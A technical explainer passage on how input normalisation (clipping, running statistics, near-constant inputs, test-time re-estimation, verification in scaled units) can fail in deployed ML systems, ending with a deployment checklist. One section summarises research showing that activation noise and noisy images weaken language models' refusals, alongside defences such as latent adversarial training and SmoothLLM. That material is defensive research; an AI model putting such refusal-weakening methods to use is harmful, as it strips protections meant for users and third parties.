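Without clipping, 400 °C would be normalised to 76, far from any training example. A ReLU network tends to extrapolate in a straight line from what it learned at the edge of the training data, so its output could become very large. Clipping limits this effect, but it also removes information about how extreme the reading was.

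Smaller shifts use up part of the available range. If the sensor moves to a room with an average temperature of 30 °C, a typical reading is normalised to 2 instead of 0 and is 15 degrees below the limit instead of 25.

Adding an input that switches from 0 to 1 whenever clipping occurs is not enough if clipping never occurred in training. That input was then always zero, so the gradient of every weight on it was zero too. Those weights keep their random initial values, and the network's response to the warning is arbitrary. A safer option is a rule outside the network that compares the raw reading with stored limits before scaling, and alerts an operator or switches to a simpler controller if the reading falls outside them.

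### Running statistics in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. There is no fixed dataset from which to compute a mean and standard deviation for normalising the inputs, and the observations change as the policy improves. For example, a simulated robot that has learned to run reaches speeds it never reached before, when it kept falling over.

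Many programs therefore update the statistics with every observation. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual update for observation number t:

δ = o_t − μ_{t−1}

μ_t = μ_{t−1} + δ/t

σ_t² = σ_{t−1}² + (δ² − σ_{t−1}²)/t

(An exact variance would multiply δ² by 1 − 1/t, which matters only in the first few steps.) Every observation has equal weight, so the statistics respond more and more slowly. After a million readings with a mean of 20, another 10,000 with a mean of 30 raise the running mean only to 20.1.

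Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots and varied over 50 implementation choices. Normalising observations with running statistics was crucial for good performance on every robot except Hopper. They found little evidence that clipping the normalised observations helped, but suggest it when a simulator might diverge and produce extreme values. Their default limit was 10 standard deviations.

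Those scores measure how quickly and how well agents learned in an unchanging simulator, so they do not show how a clipped or unclipped policy performs with a broken sensor.

*SimBa* (2024) later compared several ways of computing the statistics, using difficult simulated control tasks. Freezing the statistics after the first 5,000 steps did slightly worse than updating them throughout, and only these running statistics matched "oracle" ones computed in advance from an expert's data. Another variant normalised each observation on arrival and stored the result for later training, so the same raw reading could be stored as different values. A reading of 30 might be stored as 2 early on, when the mean is 20 and the standard deviation 5, and as 0.5 later, when they are 25 and 10. Storing raw observations and normalising them when they are used avoids this.

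In *NASDAQ*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) replaced the equal weighting with a moving average over episodes (single attempts at the task), so that old episodes gradually lose influence. They also left out episodes with abnormally low rewards, reasoning that these probably came from random exploration. The table gives average scores on five Gym tasks, relative to a standard agent, and on 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control suite (DMC). The full agent also learns to predict its next observation.

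| Agent | Normalisation | Gym | DMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without prediction | None | 1.29 | 593 |
| Without prediction | All past observations | 1.63 | 713 |
| Without prediction | Moving average | 1.55 | 744 |
| Full agent | All past observations | 1.75 | 773 |
| Full agent | Moving average | 1.79 | 805 |

Most of the gain came from normalisation itself. The moving average added a few per cent on DMC and gave mixed results on Gym. Leaving out bad episodes could also cause problems that these scores would not show. Falls and collisions earn low rewards, so the statistics describe normal operation, and states near an accident are more likely to exceed the clipping limit. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

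After training, the normalisation statistics can either be frozen or keep updating, and the software library Stable-Baselines3 has a setting for this. Continued updating hides slow faults. If a motor warms from 20 °C to 40 °C over several months, its normalised input eventually returns to near zero. With frozen statistics, the same motor produces an input of 4, which a monitor can flag. It is sensible to freeze the policy's statistics and keep a second, running set only to detect drift.

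### Inputs that hardly vary

Dividing an input by a tiny standard deviation magnifies both its noise and any later change. Suppose a valve stayed shut throughout the training data and its position sensor jittered with a standard deviation of 0.001. Standardisation scales this jitter to a standard deviation of 1, so the network receives noise as large as its informative inputs. If the valve opens to 0.5 once the system is in use, the input jumps to 500.

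The troubleshooting guide for *openpi*, a collection of models from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, lists this problem as a possible cause of a diverging training loss. Rarely used dimensions can have a very small standard deviation, or almost no gap between their 1st and 99th percentiles, which leads to huge states and actions after normalisation. For example, if a joint moves in only 0.5% of the recordings, those percentiles might be 0 and 0.002. Scaling them to −1 and 1 would turn a movement to 1.2 into 1,199. The guide suggests correcting the statistics by hand.

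Tensor Auto's *Source code for opentau.policies.normalize*, part of a package for training robot policies, handles the extreme case of a standard deviation of zero. Adding 10⁻⁸ to the divisor prevents division by zero but can turn an unexpected deviation into a value of around 100 million, so the code replaces any standard deviation below 10⁻⁸ with 1. It also logs a warning if a supposedly constant input moves by more than 0.01, because this usually means that the statistics are out of date or an earlier step has set the value to zero.

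The guard would not help with the valve, whose standard deviation of 0.001 is far above 10⁻⁸. The floor of 10⁻⁶ that Andrychowicz and colleagues used would not help either. The code also skips the warning when exporting a model to ONNX, a common deployment format, so the exported copy keeps the guard but doesn't give the warning.

A floor based on the sensor works better:

x′ = (x − m) / max(s, s_min)

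where s_min is the smallest difference that matters for the task. With s_min = 0.05, the valve's jitter shrinks to 0.02 and its opening becomes 10. The floor has the same units as the input, so one value cannot suit every column of a raw table. Even a good floor only limits the damage, because a network that never trained on an open valve has had no chance to learn what one means. Removing the input and handling the valve with a separate rule may be safer.

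### Anomalies that scaling hides

Per-sample standardisation can remove the signal a monitor should detect. Suppose temperature readings from a healthy bearing are 60, 61 and 62 °C, and those from an overheating one are 95, 96 and 97 °C. Standardising each sample makes the two sets of readings identical. It would also hide a tenfold increase in vibration.

A team might copy this preprocessing from forecasting, where Berthelier and colleagues found large benefits on some datasets. But a forecaster that uses RevIN restores the level at the end, while a monitor that outputs only "normal" or "faulty" has no such step. The monitor therefore needs the raw level and scale as extra inputs, or a separate alarm for each.

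Per-sample scaling can also create false alarms. When a machine is idle, a window of its sensor data contains only noise, which standardisation enlarges to the scale of a real signal. *Eliminating Noise in the Matrix Profile* (2019) describes this problem in the matrix profile, a method that compares each standardised window of a series with its closest match and treats a poor match as a possible anomaly. Two flat, noisy windows can look very different after scaling, although both show a machine at rest. De Paepe and colleagues estimated how much of the distance between windows came from noise and subtracted it, which improved anomaly detection on series with many flat stretches.

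Dataset-level statistics can also hide anomalies if the training data contain some. Suppose normal readings have mean 20 and standard deviation 5, but 2% of the training readings came from a faulty sensor stuck at 120. The overall mean is then 22 and the standard deviation 14.8. A new faulty reading of 60 is 8 standard deviations above the normal mean, but it scores only 2.6 with the overall statistics and would not trigger an alarm set at 3. Using the median and the median absolute deviation instead keeps the score close to 8.

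### Re-estimating statistics in use

If the data have shifted, recomputing the normalisation statistics from current inputs can restore much of the lost performance. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues tested this in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020). They recomputed the statistics in the batch normalisation layers inside image networks, not those of the inputs. Fog or low contrast shifts the activations in these layers, and normalising with statistics from the corrupted images brings them back to the scale that later layers received in training. The method needs no labels or retraining.

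On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50's relative error score fell from 76.7 to 62.2, almost as low as the best noise-trained models' scores. The score of a network already trained with strong data augmentation fell from 53.6 to 45.4. Achieving these scores requires many images with the same corruption, which a camera in steady fog might provide but a stream of unrelated photographs would not.

With few images, Schneider and colleagues blended the old and new statistics:

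blended mean = (N · training mean + n · new mean) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of new images, and N is the weight given to the training statistics, measured in images. With N = 16, eight new images get a third of the total weight. Even a single new image helped ResNet-50, probably because a convolutional layer computes each activation at many positions in the image.

Normalisation statistics computed from a small batch of sensor readings can be inaccurate, since the mean of four independent readings is typically wrong by half a standard deviation. An unusual batch is a worse problem, however large the batch is. If a cooling failure overheats all ten machines in a hall, normalising their temperatures with statistics from those same machines centres the readings around zero, which hides the fault from the network.

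Niu and colleagues also found in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) that image networks with batch normalisation adapted unreliably when batches were small, mixed several corruptions or contained an uneven sequence of classes. Networks that normalise each image separately were more stable. Re-estimating normalisation statistics from each test batch also makes the prediction for one person's input depend on other people's inputs. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), Wu and colleagues showed that malicious inputs in a batch can change the predictions for harmless ones.

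Because of these risks, there should probably be limits on how far and how fast the normalisation statistics can change, and a way to restore the old ones. Alarms should use the raw values, so that adaptation can't stop them from triggering.

### Different preprocessing in training and in use

The normalisation statistics are part of the trained model, but programs often store them separately from the weights. In *Trouble reproducing results*, a support thread, a user loaded a published policy for a simulated walking robot and could not reproduce its performance. The maintainers replied that the user had not loaded the normalisation statistics. The user's program had instead started a new running average, in which the first observation is also the mean, so that observation normalises to roughly zero whatever the robot's posture.

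In another thread, *I would like to know the normalization parameters of the base model*, a user wanted to run a published robot model outside its original software. They found the weights and configuration files but not the normalisation statistics for the robot's state and actions, and asked whether they could use other parameters instead.

Wrong action statistics are potentially more dangerous than wrong input statistics, because they directly change how far a robot moves. If the network outputs 1 and the correct standard deviation is 0.1 radians, the joint should move 0.1 radians from the mean. If the system uses another robot's standard deviation of 0.5 radians, the joint moves five times as far.

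Clipping can make unit errors look harmless. Suppose a replacement temperature sensor reports degrees Fahrenheit. Any reading above 45 °F (only 7 °C) is now clipped to the upper limit, so in a normal room the network receives a constant 5, which is within its permitted range.

Tensor Auto's code guards against missing statistics by initially setting them to infinity and stopping with an error if nothing has replaced them. A default mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 would let the program run with the wrong inputs. For dataset-level standardisation without clipping, another solution is to build the conversion into the first layer's weights, as Torres-Moreno and Gordon did, so that there is no separate file to lose.

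### Safety specifications in scaled units

Formal verification proves that a network obeys a rule for every input in a region, not just for the inputs in a test set. Engineers usually write the rule in physical units, but the network receives scaled values, so someone has to convert the rule to the same scale.

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the standard example. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its very large lookup table. Each network scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left", and recommends the one with the lowest score. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked several properties of these networks. One property requires the "clear of conflict" score to be at most 1,500 when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

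The networks scale each quantity by subtracting a mean and dividing by a range, which gives these conversions:

| Quantity | Mean | Range | Limit in raw units | Scaled limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | at least 55,947.691 | at least 0.6 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 650 | 1,100 | at least 1,145 | at least 0.45 |
| Other aircraft's speed (feet per second) | 600 | 1,200 | at most 60 | at most −0.45 |
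| "Clear of conflict" score | 7.519 | 373.95 | at most 1,500 | at most 3.991 |

A mistake in converting the rule to scaled units can make a proof meaningless, and the verifier could still report success. If an engineer scales the inputs but leaves the output limit at 1,500, the verifier checks whether the raw score stays below about 561,000, which is almost no restriction. If the engineer leaves the minimum distance in feet, the rule covers only aircraft farther away than the Moon.

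Tolerances need the same care. Allowing each scaled input to change by 0.01 permits an error of 603 feet in distance, 3.6 degrees in an angle and 11 feet per second in the aircraft's own speed. An engineer might consider one of these far too strict and another too loose.

It is safer to make the scaling part of the verified model and write the rule in physical units. Standardisation is an extra linear layer. Clipping at ±c also fits, because two ReLU units can reproduce it exactly:

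clip(x) = ReLU(x + c) − ReLU(x − c) − c

Per-sample standardisation is harder to verify because it divides by a quantity that depends on the input.

### Noise and the safety training of language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and random noise can weaken the effect of this training. It matters where the noise is added, because a poor camera can add noise to an input image, but adding noise to activations requires control over how the model runs.

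In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open-weight models. Harmful outputs increased by up to 27%, and deeper safety training gave no extra protection. The models' step-by-step reasoning remained largely intact, so an ordinary capability test might not reveal that refusals had weakened.

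This is an experimental demonstration, not an incident. Customers of a hosted model cannot normally change its activations, and anyone who holds the weights could remove the safety training in other ways. The result is more worrying as a sign that refusals are easier to disrupt than other abilities. Rounding a model's weights to save memory also disturbs its activations, but rounding errors differ from Gaussian noise, so developers would have to test their effect on refusals separately.

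There is evidence that suitable training helps models stay safe when images are noisy. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) found that many models that accept both pictures and text became easier to push into harmful answers when the picture contained simple Gaussian noise. The paper attributes this to a lack of noisy images in safety training. Fine-tuning on safety examples with noisy images made such attacks succeed less often while preserving the models' usefulness. To defend against deliberately optimised changes to an image, the researchers added a diffusion model that turns the disturbance into something closer to Gaussian noise, which the fine-tuned model could then handle.

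This remedy concerns input noise, so it does not address the problem that Shahani and Scheutz found. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) is a closer match because it disturbs activations during safety training. This training uses worst-case disturbances instead of random ones, and it made models more resistant to attempts to bypass their refusals. A direct test is needed to show whether it also protects refusals against random activation noise.

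Noise on text inputs can serve as a defence. In *SmoothLLM* (2023), Robey, Wong and colleagues randomly changed characters in several copies of a prompt and combined the model's responses. This blocked many attacks that rely on an exact string of characters, which small changes break. As in randomised smoothing, the extra copies require more computation, and too many changes make ordinary requests harder to understand.

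### Checks before and during deployment

1. Log the raw inputs as well as the scaled ones, since clipping and per-sample scaling are irreversible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends giving the policy the age and validity of each measurement too, so that a missing value of zero differs from a real zero. If a safety layer changes an action, the log should record both the proposed action and the one that the system carried out.
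2. Flag missing, stale and out-of-range values before scaling. Set the limits from the sensor's specification and the range of the training data, and decide in advance what the system does when a reading crosses them. Count clipped values for each input, since a sudden rise often means a unit error or a failed sensor.
3. Give the weights, statistics, units, input order and clipping limits a single version number, and refuse to start if any of them is missing. Keep a few raw inputs with their correct scaled values and outputs, and run them through the deployed program after every update or export. If the scaled values differ, the preprocessing has changed. If only the outputs differ, the fault lies later in the program.
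4. List every input whose standard deviation is below its sensor's resolution. Remove it or set a floor, then test what happens when it moves.
5. Test the complete system under shifted scales. Multiply each input by 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10, add constant offsets, swap plausible units and freeze a sensor at its last value. For each test, record the system's action and whether an alarm went off. A monitor should also face slow drift and a fault that affects every machine at once, because adaptive statistics are most likely to hide those.
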